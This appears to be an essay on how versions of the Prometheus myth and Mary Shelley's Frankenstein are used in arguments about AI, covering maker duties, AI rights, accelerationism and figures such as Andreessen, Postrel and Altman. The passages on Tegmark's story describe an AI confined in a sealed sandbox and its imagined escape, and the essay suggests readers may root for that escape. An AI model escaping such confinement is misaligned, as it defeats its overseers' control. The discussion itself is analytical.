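# The Prometheus Myth in Arguments about Artificial Intelligence

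## The ancient myth and its conflicting versions

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) invoke Prometheus because his story covers two subjects they often want to discuss, giving human beings a powerful technology and, in some versions, making a thinking creature out of clay.

Prometheus is a Titan, one of the older family of Greek gods whom Zeus and the Olympians overthrew. He steals fire for human beings, and Zeus chains him up and sends an eagle to eat his liver. Most people remember about that much. Ancient authors disagreed over nearly everything else, including whether Zeus was right, who suffered for the theft, and whether Prometheus had made human beings. A writer who brings Prometheus into a discussion of AI is using him as a frame, a familiar story or image that presents some features of a subject and leaves out others. The features it presents depend largely on which version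 of Prometheus the writer has in mind.

### Humans pay for the fire

The oldest surviving versions come from a single poet, who composed around 700 BC. Hesiod, in the *Theogony* (lines 507–616), starts the quarrel with a dinner. Gods and mortals are settling a dispute at a place called Mecone, and Prometheus carves the ox (535–557). He hides the good meat under the stomach, dresses up the bones in shining fat, and invites Zeus to choose. Zeus sees through the trick, takes the bones anyway, and starts planning harm to humans. (The episode also explains why Greeks burned bones on their altars.)

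Zeus withholds fire out of anger, and Prometheus steals it in a hollow fennel stalk (561–569). As punishment, Zeus chains Prometheus, drives a shaft through his middle and sends an eagle to eat his liver, which grows back each night (521–525). Much later Heracles kills the eagle with the consent of Zeus, who wants glory for his son (526–534). Zeus also punishes humans, who had stolen nothing. "As the price of fire" he has the craft god Hephaestus form a woman out of earth, and Athena dresses her (570–584). Hesiod says that all women descend from her and compares them to drones eating what the bees bring in. Misogyny is central to his version, since he treats living with women as the penalty.

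Pandora, the first woman, has no name in the *Theogony*. Hesiod names her in *Works and Days* (lines 42–105), where he explains why people have to work. One day's labour would have fed a person for a year, but Zeus hid that easy living from humans, and hid fire as well. When Prometheus steals the fire, Zeus laughs aloud and promises humans an evil that they will be glad to embrace (54–59). On his orders, the gods make Pandora and send her to humans as the penalty for the theft. Hephaestus mixes earth with water, Athena is to teach her weaving, Aphrodite is to add grace and longing, and Hermes gives her lies and a deceitful nature (60–79). Her name means "the All-endowed", because every god on Olympus contributed something.

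Hermes delivers Pandora to Prometheus's brother, Epimetheus. Prometheus, whose name means something like "forethought", or "someone who thinks ahead" in Ian Johnston's 2012 translation of *Prometheus Bound*, had told his brother never to accept a gift from Zeus. Epimetheus, whose name means "afterthought", takes her anyway, and Hesiod adds that he understood only afterwards, when the evil was already his (85–89). Pandora lifts the lid of a large jar (the box is a later alteration), and sickness and trouble spread over the earth. Only Hope stays behind, under the rim (90–99). Hesiod does not explain whether the jar keeps Hope safe for humans or keeps it away from them, and readers have argued about it ever since.

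In Hugh Evelyn-White's translation of *Works and Days*, Prometheus steals fire "again for men", which suggests that humans had fire before the quarrel and that Prometheus returned it. That fits poorly with the idea of fire as a new invention. The only artificial creature in Hesiod's telling of the theft is Pandora, and Prometheus does not help make her. Both of Hesiod's accounts end with much the same moral, that nobody can escape the will of Zeus (*Theogony* 613–616; *Works and Days* 105).

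### The giver pays

The ox and Pandora are missing from *Prometheus Bound*, the tragedy that ancient readers attributed to Aeschylus, which Herbert Weir Smyth translated in 1926. In the play, Zeus is a new ruler who has just overthrown his father Cronus with the help of Prometheus's advice (199–225). Hephaestus, who has to rivet Prometheus to the rock, remarks, "Everyone is harsh whose power is new" (35). Zeus plans to destroy the human race and replace it with another, and only Prometheus opposes him (228–236).

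So the theft becomes part of a rescue, and Prometheus gives humans much more than fire. He first tells the chorus that he stopped mortals from foreseeing their deaths by planting "blind hopes" in them (250–252). The chorus calls this a great benefit, though it is strange that the god of forethought helps people by taking away some of their foresight. Prometheus then says that he also gave them fire, from which they will learn many arts (254–256).

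Prometheus describes the arts in a long speech (442–506). Before him, he says, people lived underground like ants, and had eyes and ears but made no sense of what they saw and heard. He gave them reason. He taught them to tell the seasons by the stars, to count, and to write, so that they could hold everything in memory. He yoked animals and built the first ships. He showed people how to mix medicines, how to read the future in dreams and in the flight of birds, and where to find metals underground. Fire barely comes up in the speech, except as a source of omens. Along with fire, Prometheus claims to have given humans *techne*, the Greek word for craft or technical skill. He boasts that every *techne* mortals have comes from him (505–506).

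The word is used less triumphantly elsewhere in the play. In the opening scene Hephaestus curses his own handicraft because it obliges him to chain up a relative. Power, whom Zeus has sent to supervise, tells him that the craft is in no way to blame (45–47). The argument over whether to blame the tool is evidently old, and here the tyrant's enforcer defends the tool. Prometheus later concedes that skill is far weaker than Necessity (514).

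In this version, Prometheus is punished but humans are not. He insists that he acted knowingly: "of my own will I erred" (266). Yet he admits that he had not expected a punishment like this one (268–270), though he had earlier told the audience that nothing could happen to him unforeseen (101–103). Power cruelly mocks the name Prometheus ("forethought"), saying the gods were wrong to give it to him, since he now needs forethought to free himself (85–87).

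Prometheus can bargain with Zeus because only he can tell him how to avoid a future marriage that will produce a son stronger than Zeus (764–770, 907–927). He refuses to tell until Zeus frees him, and he is still keeping the secret when the play ends with Zeus's storm breaking over him. But Prometheus is not simply a hero. The essay *Revolutionary Prometheus* points out that he grows more like the tyrant as the play goes on. He looks forward to the arrival of a ruler with a weapon stronger than the thunderbolt, and the essay observes that the outlook for humans caught in such a conflict would be bleak.

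A sequel, *Prometheus Unbound*, told of Prometheus's release, but only fragments survive. In those collected on the Theoi website, the other Titans arrive, now free by Zeus's mercy. Prometheus describes the eagle, which in this play comes every third day, and Heracles prays to Apollo to guide his arrow. Prometheus greets his rescuer as the dearest son of an enemy. The later Greek writer Athenaeus cites the play for the claim that people wear garlands in memory of Prometheus's bonds. There is little evidence of how he and Zeus settled their quarrel beyond Prometheus's prediction, in the surviving play, that the two will one day be friends (189–192). Jobe (2024), in *Aeschylus' Prometheus Unbound*, proposes a full ending in which Hermes announces a pardon and Prometheus gives up his secret in return. This is a reasonable guess, but as Jobe acknowledges, no ancient source describes the conclusion.

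The dispute over who wrote *Prometheus Bound* makes the guess less certain. No ancient writer is known to have doubted that Aeschylus wrote it. Most classicists now think someone else did, according to Manousakis (2017), in *Michael Psellos on Prometheus Bound*, although a few still defend Aeschylus's authorship. Doubts about the choral odes were in print by 1856, when two German scholars found that the odes did not match Aeschylus's workmanship, and a 1977 book by Mark Griffith turned the minority view into the usual one. *Revolutionary Prometheus* mentions Aeschylus's son Euphorion as the favoured candidate and also argues that a later writer modelled *Prometheus Bound* on an earlier *Prometheus Unbound*. If so, the reconciliation was not written as an answer to the Zeus of *Prometheus Bound*.

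The poet Percy Shelley could not bear "reconciling the Champion with the Oppressor of mankind", so he wrote his own *Prometheus Unbound* (1820), in which the ruler falls. Later admirers, including Karl Marx, took the defiant Prometheus of the tragedy as an emblem of progress and revolt, while Hesiod's trickster had fewer admirers.

### Skill without justice

Plato's dialogue *Protagoras* contains a third version of Prometheus, which may be the most useful one for thinking about technology and government. Socrates argues that nobody can teach people to be good citizens. He observes that the Athenian Assembly listens only to builders when it discusses a building but listens to anybody when it discusses policy, and he takes this as evidence that there are no experts in policy (319b–d). Protagoras, who teaches citizenship professionally, replies with a fable (320c–322d).

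In Plato's *Protagoras*, the gods mould the mortal creatures inside the earth and put the brothers Prometheus and Epimetheus in charge of equipping them. Epimetheus asks to hand out the abilities himself. He starts well, giving some animals strength without speed, small ones wings or burrows, and prey animals many young. But when he reaches humans, he has nothing left. Man is "naked, unshod, unbedded, unarmed" (321c), and the day for coming up into the light has arrived. Prometheus, who was supposed to inspect the work, steals fire together with skill in the arts from the workshop that Hephaestus and Athena share. He cannot get political skill, because Zeus keeps it in his citadel, behind terrible guards (321d).

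With what they have, humans develop speech and religion and make houses, clothes and beds. But they live scattered, and wild beasts kill them. When they gather in cities for protection, they wrong one another so badly that they scatter again and go on dying (322a–c). Zeus fears that the whole race will perish, so he sends Hermes to bring them "respect and right" (*aidos* and *dike*, roughly a sense of shame and a sense of justice). Hermes asks whether to distribute these as the arts are distributed, where one doctor is enough for many patients. Zeus answers that everyone must have a share, because cities cannot exist if only a few do (322c–d).

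The fable bears on technology that outruns institutions because its people gain technical skill before they can live together under rules. The skill comes quickly, by theft, while the capacity to live under rules comes later and from elsewhere. In the interval, people who are good at making things nearly die out because they have no way of restraining one another, not because of fire or an angry god. A craft also needs only a few specialists, whereas a city cannot hold together if only a few of its people possess justice. More *techne* would not have supplied what was missing, and nobody in the fable suggests giving the fire back.

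Protagoras wanted to show that political virtue belongs to everyone and can be learned, so his story should be applied to technology policy with some caution. *Cheaters Win When They Make the Rules* also reads his speech this way. In the fable, Zeus gives people justice complete and all at once, which doesn't help a society that has to build its own institutions. Protagoras seems to notice this, since as soon as the story is over he argues that people acquire civic virtue by teaching and practice (323c). Zeus, who wants to destroy humanity in *Prometheus Bound*, saves it from extinction here, while Prometheus is a harried official who later stands trial for theft because of his brother's mistake (322a).

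### Where the clay comes from

Prometheus does not create human beings in any of these accounts. In *Prometheus Bound*, humans already exist when Zeus takes power, and Zeus is the only god who plans to create a race. James George Frazer observed in a note to his 1921 edition of Apollodorus's *The Library* that in the earliest versions Prometheus is the benefactor of mankind, not its creator.

Other sources describe Prometheus as a potter who made humans from clay. Ovid, in the *Metamorphoses* (1.76–88), gives two accounts of human origins without choosing between them. Either the creator god made humans from divine seed, or Prometheus mixed fresh earth with rainwater and moulded it into the image of the gods. The passage mentions neither the theft of fire nor Prometheus's punishment. Later in the same book, Prometheus's son Deucalion, one of two survivors of a great flood, wishes he had his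 father's art of breathing life into clay.

Modern writers often merge the potter with the thief, as some ancient writers did. Apollodorus says in a single sentence (1.7.1) that Prometheus moulded men out of water and earth and also gave them fire. In the satirist Lucian's *Prometheus* (section 13), Prometheus, speaking in his own defence, says his great offence against the gods was to make "creatures out of mud" and set them moving. He finds Zeus's anger absurd, unless "he is afraid of another revolt" (in the Fowlers' 1905 translation). Lucian was joking, but his Prometheus, in trouble for making creatures that might turn on their superiors, is much closer than the fire thief to the figure Mary Shelley had in mind when she subtitled *Frankenstein* "The Modern Prometheus".

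### Five roles

The versions of the myth share roughly the same five roles: a giver, a gift, a ruler, the receivers and a penalty. They differ in the character of whoever fills those roles.

| Version | Giver | Gift | Ruler | Receivers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesiod | A trickster | Fire | Zeus, whom nobody can outwit | Humans, who lose an easy life | Chains for Prometheus, Pandora for humans |
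| *Prometheus Bound* | A rebel with a secret | Fire, blind hopes and every *techne* | Zeus, a new tyrant | Humans, whom Zeus meant to destroy | Torture for Prometheus alone |
| *Protagoras* | An official covering for his brother | Fire and *techne*, without political skill | Zeus, who supplies justice | Humans, unarmed and quarrelsome | A trial for Prometheus |
| Lucian | A sculptor | Life | Zeus, perhaps afraid of revolt | Humans, who are also the thing made | Punishment for the making |

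Applying the story to AI also requires role assignment, which means deciding who or what stands for Prometheus, the fire, Zeus, the humans and the punishment. The Greek texts do not settle that choice, and small changes in it alter the argument a great deal. If AI is the fire, it is a tool in human hands, and the company that releases it is Prometheus. In an argument based on Lucian's version, the company is still Prometheus, but the AI takes the place of the humans, as a made thing that may have purposes of its own. A reader of Hesiod could just as well cast the AI as Pandora and the engineers as Hephaestus, who made her on someone else's orders.

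## Frankenstein and the duties of a maker

The subtitle of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818) refers mostly to the Prometheus who made humans from clay. The novel's title page quotes three lines from Milton's *Paradise Lost* in which Adam complains to God, his maker, and demands to know whether he ever asked to be moulded from clay.

Shelley's maker, Victor Frankenstein, is a young man from Geneva who works out how to give life to dead matter while studying at the university in Ingolstadt. He talks of animating "the lifeless clay", though he collects his materials from charnel houses, a dissecting room and a slaughterhouse. According to the preface, some scientific writers of the day thought such an event "not of impossible occurrence". Shelley moved the making of humans from myth into research, where another person with enough skill might repeat it. Victor still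 echoes the stolen fire when he hopes to "pour a torrent of light into our dark world". But the novel has no Zeus to forbid the experiment or punish him for it, and the creature punishes him instead.

### What happens in the novel

The political theorist Langdon Winner complained in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that most people know the story from films. In the usual film version, as he summarises it, the monster goes wrong because a deranged assistant stole a criminal's brain by mistake, whereas the creature in Shelley's novel has no faulty part.

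Victor works alone for nearly two years in "a solitary chamber, or rather cell" at the top of the house. He tells nobody what he is doing and stops writing to his family. He makes the body about eight feet tall because small parts slow him down, and this shortcut gives the creature the strength that later makes it impossible to control. One November night the creature opens a yellow eye and moves, and Victor, who had chosen its features for their beauty, runs out of the room in disgust. He wakes later to find the creature holding back the bed curtain, making sounds, with one hand stretched out. Victor runs again. When he finds his rooms empty the next day, he claps his hands for joy and doesn't try to find out where the creature has gone. Winner mistakenly says that Victor confides in an old friend at this point, but Victor tells his friend Henry Clerval nothing.

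The creature has to work out everything for himself, and at first he cannot tell one sense from another. He discovers fire when he comes upon one that beggars have left, rather than receiving it from a Titan. He enjoys the warmth, puts his hand into the embers and wonders that "the same cause should produce such opposite effects". He has to leave the fire behind because he cannot make more. Villagers drive him off with stones. He hides in a hovel beside a cottage, watches the De Lacey family through a crack, and stops taking their food once he realises they are going hungry. At night he gathers firewood for them. He learns to speak and read by listening while the son, Felix, teaches a foreign visitor from a history of fallen empires. Later he finds a copy of *Paradise Lost*, and he discovers the diary of the experiment in a coat he took from Victor's rooms. When he shows himself to the family,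 they are terrified.

By the time Victor and the creature meet again, on a glacier in the Alps, the creature has killed Victor's young brother William, and a court has executed a servant, Justine, for the murder. The creature asks Victor to hear him out, then asks for a female companion, with whom he promises to leave human society. Victor agrees, but partway through the work he changes his mind and tears the second body to pieces while the creature watches. The creature then kills Victor's friend Clerval and, on Victor's wedding night, his bride Elizabeth. As the Athenaeum Review points out, Victor had promised to tell Elizabeth everything the day after the wedding.

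### Percy Shelley's liberator

Two years after *Frankenstein*, Mary Shelley's husband Percy published a very different version of the myth, *Prometheus Unbound* (1820). In the preface he called Prometheus "the type of the highest perfection of moral and intellectual nature". His Prometheus is a prisoner who makes no creature, and his release brings down Jupiter, the poem's Zeus, along with thrones and prisons. People are free and equal afterwards, although the Stanford Humanities Center's *A Tale of Two Prometheuses in Many Parts* observes that they still live with chance and death.

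Winner suspects that Mary Shelley meant the novel as a criticism of ideals like these. That is plausible, but the poem came later, so she can only have been answering opinions her husband already held. She also did more than turn his hero into a villain, because her creature resembles Prometheus too. Percy Shelley thought Milton's Satan the character closest to his Prometheus, and the creature tells Victor, "I ought to be thy Adam; but I am rather the fallen angel". The creature suffers at the hands of a more fortunate being and rebels against him, so he resembles the chained Titan of the Greek tragedy about as much as Victor resembles the potter.

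### The case against making the creature

Many readers take the novel as a warning not to build such things at all. Victor draws the same lesson from his own story. He tells it to Robert Walton, an explorer sailing for the North Pole, but refuses to reveal how he gave life to the body, and asks Walton to learn from him "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". *What Is Special About Human Beings?* (The Culturist, 2026), a newsletter essay on the novel, likewise draws from it parallels with modern AI and warnings about technological hubris.

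Victor is not a very reliable witness, because blaming knowledge lets him avoid blaming himself. His rule is also narrower than a ban on seeking knowledge. He thinks a study is unlawful if it weakens a person's affections, and he says that if people had always followed this rule, "America would have been discovered more gradually" and the empires of Mexico and Peru would have survived. He is arguing about pace and state of mind more than about forbidden discoveries. On his deathbed he tells Walton to avoid ambition, then partly takes it back because someone else may succeed where he failed.

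Better evidence for this reading comes from the second creature. Victor stops work on her because she "might refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation", and because the pair might have children who would endanger the human race. His reasoning is rather good, and people who want AI developers to hold off on building systems they may be unable to control argue in much the same way that a maker cannot bind a new being with somebody else's promise, that the beings may multiply, and that the people who would bear the risk never agreed to it.

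But Victor asks these questions only after he has made the first creature. By then it is stronger than he is and is holding him to his promise, and when he refuses, it kills two more people. Applied to AI, the lesson is largely about timing, because it is safest to decide against building something before the first one exists.

### The case against leaving him

Winner thinks Victor goes wrong just after the creature comes to life, when he runs out of the room. He thinks the whole novel is about things that people have created "not in a context of sufficient care". Victor first believes that his creation will be perfect, and later that it is a disaster he can do nothing about, so in both cases he sees no work left for him to do. Winner extends this to technology in general, which he calls a "license to forget", because people want to use a machine without having to think about how it works.

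The French anthropologist Bruno Latour came to a similar view in *Love Your Monsters*, an essay on environmental politics that first appeared in 2012 and does not discuss AI. He argued that Victor's crime was that "he abandoned the creature to itself", and compared this to parents giving up on their children's education. Latour wants people who release a technology to stay involved and deal with its unexpected consequences. He interprets the precautionary principle (the rule that governments may act on a danger before the science is certain) as a demand for such continuing care, while others see it as a reason to abstain.

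Other writers have since applied the idea to AI. Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters?* contrasted Latour's reading with Elon Musk's plans to settle Mars, which it treated as a larger version of Victor's flight. Patricca (2026) wrote "We are Victor now" in a Chicago newspaper column, *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, though reining in a creation is not quite the same as caring for it. Luzzi (2026), in the *Time* essay *AI's Frankenstein Moment*, also argued that the novel can help people understand and address AI.

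Much in the novel supports this reading. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," the creature says on the glacier, and his kindness to the cottagers is evidence for his claim. Victor admits that he felt for the first time "what the duties of a creator towards his creature were". But the creature is arguing his own case and threatening Victor as he does so. He offers Victor copies of letters to prove his story about the cottagers, but no letter could prove that he would be harmless if he were happy, which is what Victor most needs to know.

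Winner also understates the creature's guilt when he says that it caused William's death unintentionally. In the novel, the creature learns that the boy is a Frankenstein, strangles him, exults over the body and plants evidence on Justine. He had wept over the fate of the native peoples of America, so he knew what killing was. Victor was not the only person to reject him. Villagers threw stones at him before he had hurt anybody, and a more devoted maker would still have had to find him a place among people.

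Clive Hamilton, in *Love Your Scapegoats*, objected to Latour by rewriting the plot. In his version Victor is only an anxious assistant, and the real maker is his chemistry professor, who glories in the creation instead of running away. This complicates applying the abandonment reading to AI, because AI companies usually sell their products, watch how people use them and release new versions rather than flee from them. Telling these companies not to abandon their creations requires little of them unless it means something specific, such as testing a system before release, monitoring it afterwards and keeping the ability to correct or withdraw it.

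Some of that work belongs to alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Victor did none of it. He assumed that a new species "would bless me as its creator" and didn't consider what else it might want. Kindness might still have won the creature over, but Victor had made him too big and quick to correct by force. Anyone who intends to supervise a creation has to build one they can supervise, so the second reading depends partly on the first.

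Winner noticed a further difficulty with large organisations, which divide their decisions among so many people that everybody has an excuse. He describes such systems as "vast webs of extenuating circumstances". The novel does not help with this difficulty, because Victor is one man and knows what he did. Winner also quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who argued that a programmer may not know what an evolving program will do and so does not have full responsibility for it. Winner objects that, on this view, nobody could hold the programmer to account if the program turned lethal.

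### What a maker might owe

If AI systems cannot suffer, their makers' duties are all to other people. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, considers the possibility that they could suffer, and uses the creature's plea on the glacier as its epigraph. The paper discusses "human-grade" AI, meaning a system with humanlike reasoning and a humanlike capacity for joy and suffering. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must account for it, and that there could be AIs that do not differ from humans in any relevant respect. Such AIs would deserve about as much consideration as humans do. In their view only psychological and social differences are relevant, so it does not matter what a being is made of or whether somebody manufactured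 it.

Schwitzgebel and Garza answer an objection close to Victor's own attitude. While he was still at work, Victor reflected that no father could claim his child's gratitude as completely as he would deserve that of his creatures. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine someone who builds a robot for $1,000, pays $10 a month to maintain it, and then decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, the owner replies that it owes him its life and should be thankful for the time it has had. They compare him to a couple who painlessly kill their happy child on his ninth birthday because they would rather buy a boat. The child does owe his existence to his parents, but that does not entitle them to take his life in return.

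Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that people who make a human-grade AI owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because they chose to create it and probably chose much of its character, perhaps including how happy it is by default. *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, 2024) applies the point about origins to artificial life more widely.

The comparison with parents is persuasive for the kind of being they describe. It is much harder to tell whether any actual system is such a being, and appearances are a poor guide. When Schwitzgebel watched ASIMO, a small humanoid robot made by Honda, perform at Disneyland, he found it so cute that he would have been very reluctant to shoot it, though he thought it no more conscious than a laptop. Conversely, an ugly or boxy machine with real feelings might get too little sympathy. In Shelley's novel, the blind father De Lacey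 listens kindly to the creature, but his children react with horror when they come home and see it.

Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore advise designers to build systems that prompt the right reactions from users, and to avoid building any whose moral status is unclear. The second recommendation is another argument for restraint, this time for the creature's sake. But in *The Full Rights Dilemma*, Schwitzgebel (2023) thinks that AI systems with debatable personhood might arrive soon. People would then have to risk either sacrificing real human interests for things without comparable interests or wronging persons very badly. Duties to a system can also conflict with supervising it. Confining a tool and rewriting it when it misbehaves is ordinary caution, but doing so to a person would need a strong justification.

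### The Frankenstein complex

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov thought the fear of artificial beings was mostly a prejudice. He called it the "Frankenstein complex", and in his robot stories, which he began writing around 1940, manufacturers build a rule against harming humans into every robot. (Many of the plots turn on such rules having odd results.)

Eighty years later, the literary scholar Falk (2020) made a different objection in *Artificial Stupidity*. He argued that "Frankenstein Syndrome", the fear of a superhuman machine that escapes control, was distracting the public from machines that were already causing trouble by being stupid. Unlike the systems Falk saw around him, Shelley's creature goes from complete ignorance to literacy and cunning within months, which is why Falk considered him the first modern superintelligence.

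Falk's main example was GoogLeNet, an image-recognition program from 2014. By his account, it correctly identified 93.33% of 150,000 new pictures. But it had only 1,000 categories and could not detect when a picture belonged to none of them, so it would give an absurd answer with complete confidence. Following Kant, Falk called this stupidity of judgement, which means having the right concepts and misapplying them. He was troubled that related programs were identifying people in airports. He also worried about what such machines do to their users, and found an example in Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, where a knight leaves punishing criminals to an obedient iron man and becomes lazier and more detached as a result.

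Falk wrote that a system like GoogLeNet would clearly never rebel, and he was right about GoogLeNet. But by late 2026 general-purpose models were writing software, carrying out long tasks on their own and proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and developers were testing them for attempts to evade human control. It is no longer reasonable to treat the fear of a superhuman machine as a distraction. Falk's other worry, about machine stupidity, still applies. He argued that the more concepts a system has, the more of them it can misapply. A very capable machine can therefore still be stupid in his sense, and its users may trust it more than they trusted earlier systems.

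### A machine called Prometheus

Max Tegmark, a physicist who writes about the risks of AI, gave the name Prometheus to the AI itself in a 2017 story, which Nautilus published as *The Last Invention of Man*. The story follows the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a company. Their AI is especially good at designing AI systems. They launch it at 9 a.m. on a Friday. By 10 a.m. it has redesigned itself, and by 2 p.m. its fifth version has left them awestruck. Prometheus earns about a million dollars a day from online piecework, then makes films, and later writes research reports, which the Omegas present to human engineers as the work of colleagues elsewhere.

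The Omegas do not know how the AI's goals will change as it improves. They keep it off the internet and test its programs inside a sealed, simulated computer, nicknamed Pandora's Box, whose memory they erase after each task. Like Victor, they work in secret, and their families think they are away on a corporate retreat. Unlike him, they stay and watch what they have made. They also believe that somebody less idealistic would otherwise build such an AI first, an excuse Victor did not have. They follow neither lesson of *Frankenstein* very closely, since they build the AI anyway and, so far as the story shows, never wonder whether they owe it anything.

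The name "Prometheus" makes it harder to take the Omegas' precautions at face value. If they had called the machine "System 4", confining it would look sensible. But a reader who knows *Prometheus Bound* will remember that Zeus chained Prometheus for helping human beings, and the AI brings people new technologies, as the Titan did. That puts the Omegas in the place of Zeus, as new rulers who need their captive's foresight, and the reader may half want the captive to escape.

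Prometheus the Titan acted out of pity for mortals, but Tegmark gives his AI no such motive, and the Omegas confine it because they cannot be sure what it will want. The name Prometheus suggests a kindness that nothing in the plot establishes, while the AI's other nickname, Pandora, suggests danger, since Pandora's jar held evils. Later in *Life 3.0*, which opens with this story, Tegmark imagines the AI escaping. Readers who know both names have reason to cheer and reason to be afraid, but they have not yet learned anything about what the AI wants.

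## The theft of fire in arguments for speeding up or restraining AI

If AI is compared to the fire Prometheus stole, the argument is about who should have it and who bears the consequences when it causes harm. People who want AI developed faster disagree about whether the myth supports their case.

### Andreessen and Postrel

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen traces the fear of AI to a fear "deeply coded into our culture" that our own technology will rise up and destroy us. He writes that the Greeks expressed this fear through Prometheus, whom the gods tortured for bringing people the destructive power of fire. He allows that such stories may once have had a use, since fire can burn down a city. But he thinks they leave out the much larger benefits of new technology and stir up emotion when people should be reasoning.

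Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen put the myth under the heading "Lies". He wrote that Prometheus "haunts our nightmares" in updated forms such as Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator. Hagy (2023) described this in *Fortune* as a call to get past our fear of the myth, and The Free Market Futurist, a pro-technology newsletter, agreed with the line outright.

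Virginia Postrel, a former editor of the magazine *Reason*, answered him in *The Myth of Prometheus Is Not a Cautionary Tale*. She begins her response to his account of the Greeks by writing "No" four times. Prometheus stole fire to stop Zeus from wiping out humanity, she writes, and the punishment is evidence that Zeus was a tyrant, not that fire is dangerous. She calls it "a myth founded in gratitude". The Libertarian Futurist Society evidently also sees Prometheus as a defiant benefactor, since, as Grossberg explains in *Who was Prometheus?*, it named its science-fiction awards after him.

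Postrel is right about *Prometheus Bound*. She quotes from its long speech on the arts, and an abstract from the Society for Classical Studies shows how bold that speech was. Prometheus calls writing, a human skill, the mother of the Muses, whereas Hesiod had made them the daughters of Zeus and the goddess Memory.

But Postrel writes about "the ancient myth" as though it had only one version. In Hesiod, humans lose an easy life and receive Pandora, and nobody thanks Prometheus. Postrel also says that Prometheus knew the likely consequences, though even in the play his punishment surprises him. She takes Andreessen's error as a sign of how deeply people have absorbed hostility to technology, but he may have been remembering a different version.

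Hesiod's version doesn't support Andreessen's reading, though. In his poems, humans suffer because Zeus is angry, and the fire itself hurts nobody. By Postrel's account, Andreessen said on a podcast that the myth concentrates on fire as a weapon, but nobody uses it as one in Hesiod or the play, where the weapon is Zeus's thunderbolt. The fire doesn't rise up against anyone either. That fear comes from the other branch of the tradition, from Lucian's joke about mud creatures and from *Frankenstein*, which Andreessen summarises as a story about "the technology for eternal life". The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, was "pretty sure" that Andreessen had never read the novel.

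Andreessen has a reason to keep the two branches apart, because his main argument is that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. If he is right, AI can be compared to the fire but not to the creature. But the toaster comparison fit the systems of 2023 better than it fits those of late 2026, and a system does not have to be alive to do damage while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it. Jacobs noticed that the comparison is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's promise, earlier in the same essay, that every child will have an AI tutor with infinite patience and compassion.

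The manifesto becomes oddly Promethean once Andreessen has dismissed the name. He praises *techne*, using the Greek word, and wants people to rebel against the status quo and bring home the spoils for their community. He writes that humans no longer cower before lightning because "the lightning works for us", which goes further than stealing fire, since lightning belongs to Zeus. He also argues that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". The Prometheus of the tragedy could have said much the same about leaving mortals to Zeus. Andreessen's argument about AI is incomplete because he counts deaths from delay but leaves out any from haste.

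### Taking the name willingly

Andreessen describes himself as an accelerationist, someone who holds that technology should develop faster and with fewer restraints. Ten years earlier, Williams and Srnicek (2013) had used the same word for a radical left politics in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*. They declared that only "a Promethean politics of maximal mastery" could solve global problems or defeat capitalism.

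Capitalism has the role of Zeus for Williams and Srnicek, because they think it holds technology back at least as much as it releases it. It produces slightly better gadgets, they argue, when people might have had space travel and shorter working hours. They want a planned economy to take over the existing machinery. Andreessen calls central planning a "doom loop", so his Zeus is roughly the planned economy that they treat as Prometheus. Both manifestos draw on Nick Land, a philosopher who imagined capitalism building a planetary intelligence that would eventually discard human beings. Andreessen borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" with approval, but insists that the machine works for us. Williams and Srnicek object that Land confused speed with acceleration, which for them also requires a society to choose its direction.

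They qualify "mastery" more than the slogan suggests. They give up the old hope of calculating the future exactly, and say that people can only estimate likely ranges of outcomes and improvise as they learn more. They also warn readers never to believe that technology will be enough to save them. But they find a place for secrecy and exclusion in political action, and it is easy to see why a critic in boundary 2 called accelerationism paternalistic. The critic also thought that internet entrepreneurs would be delighted to hear such ideas from the left.

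O'Sullivan's *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis* discusses the philosopher Ray Brassier as another thinker inspired by Land. Brassier wrote the more careful defence, *Prometheanism and Its Critics* (2014). By Prometheanism he meant the view that humans should set no limit in advance on remaking nature, society or themselves. He was answering Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who feared that technologies for redesigning human beings would upset a balance between what people make and what they are given. Brassier replied that such a balance makes sense only if somebody set it, and that if nobody made the world for a purpose, nobody set a limit on how far people may change it.

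This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the limits are sacred, but it is much weaker against limits that people choose because a particular machine looks dangerous. Most proposals to restrain AI are of the second kind.

The AI industry also uses Prometheus as a brand name. Microsoft used it for the AI model behind its 2023 Bing search engine, Meta for a very large data centre in Ohio, and Jeff Bezos for a start-up, Project Prometheus.

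### Altman and the small priesthood

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did offer an argument when the comparison to Prometheus came up in a *Vanity Fair* interview in October 2026. *Sam Altman Thinks He's the Prometheus of Silicon Valley* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that, when asked how he would like history to remember him, Altman said he would prefer the history books to leave him out. But he hoped people would credit OpenAI with making AI something that empowered everyone, like fire or electricity. "It was something that people were given," he said, and not something that happened to them. When the interviewer observed that he was describing Prometheus, Altman agreed that this was closer than other comparisons. The headline is a bit stronger than what he said, because the interviewer offered the role and Altman accepted it.

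OpenAI is fairly easy to cast as Prometheus, with AI as the fire and everybody who might use it as the humans. Zeus is a group of Silicon Valley insiders who, according to Altman, believed that "only a small priesthood should get access to AI" and would have decided for everyone else how to share the benefits. OpenAI bet instead that giving people this "superpower" would do far more good than harm.

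The fear behind this is reasonable. Yildirim links it to talk of a "permanent underclass", the idea that a small elite will gain enormous power over everyone else if companies keep the best models to themselves or price them out of reach. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had recently revived that worry by offering the public a weakened model, Fable, while restricting the stronger one, Mythos, to selected companies and government bodies.

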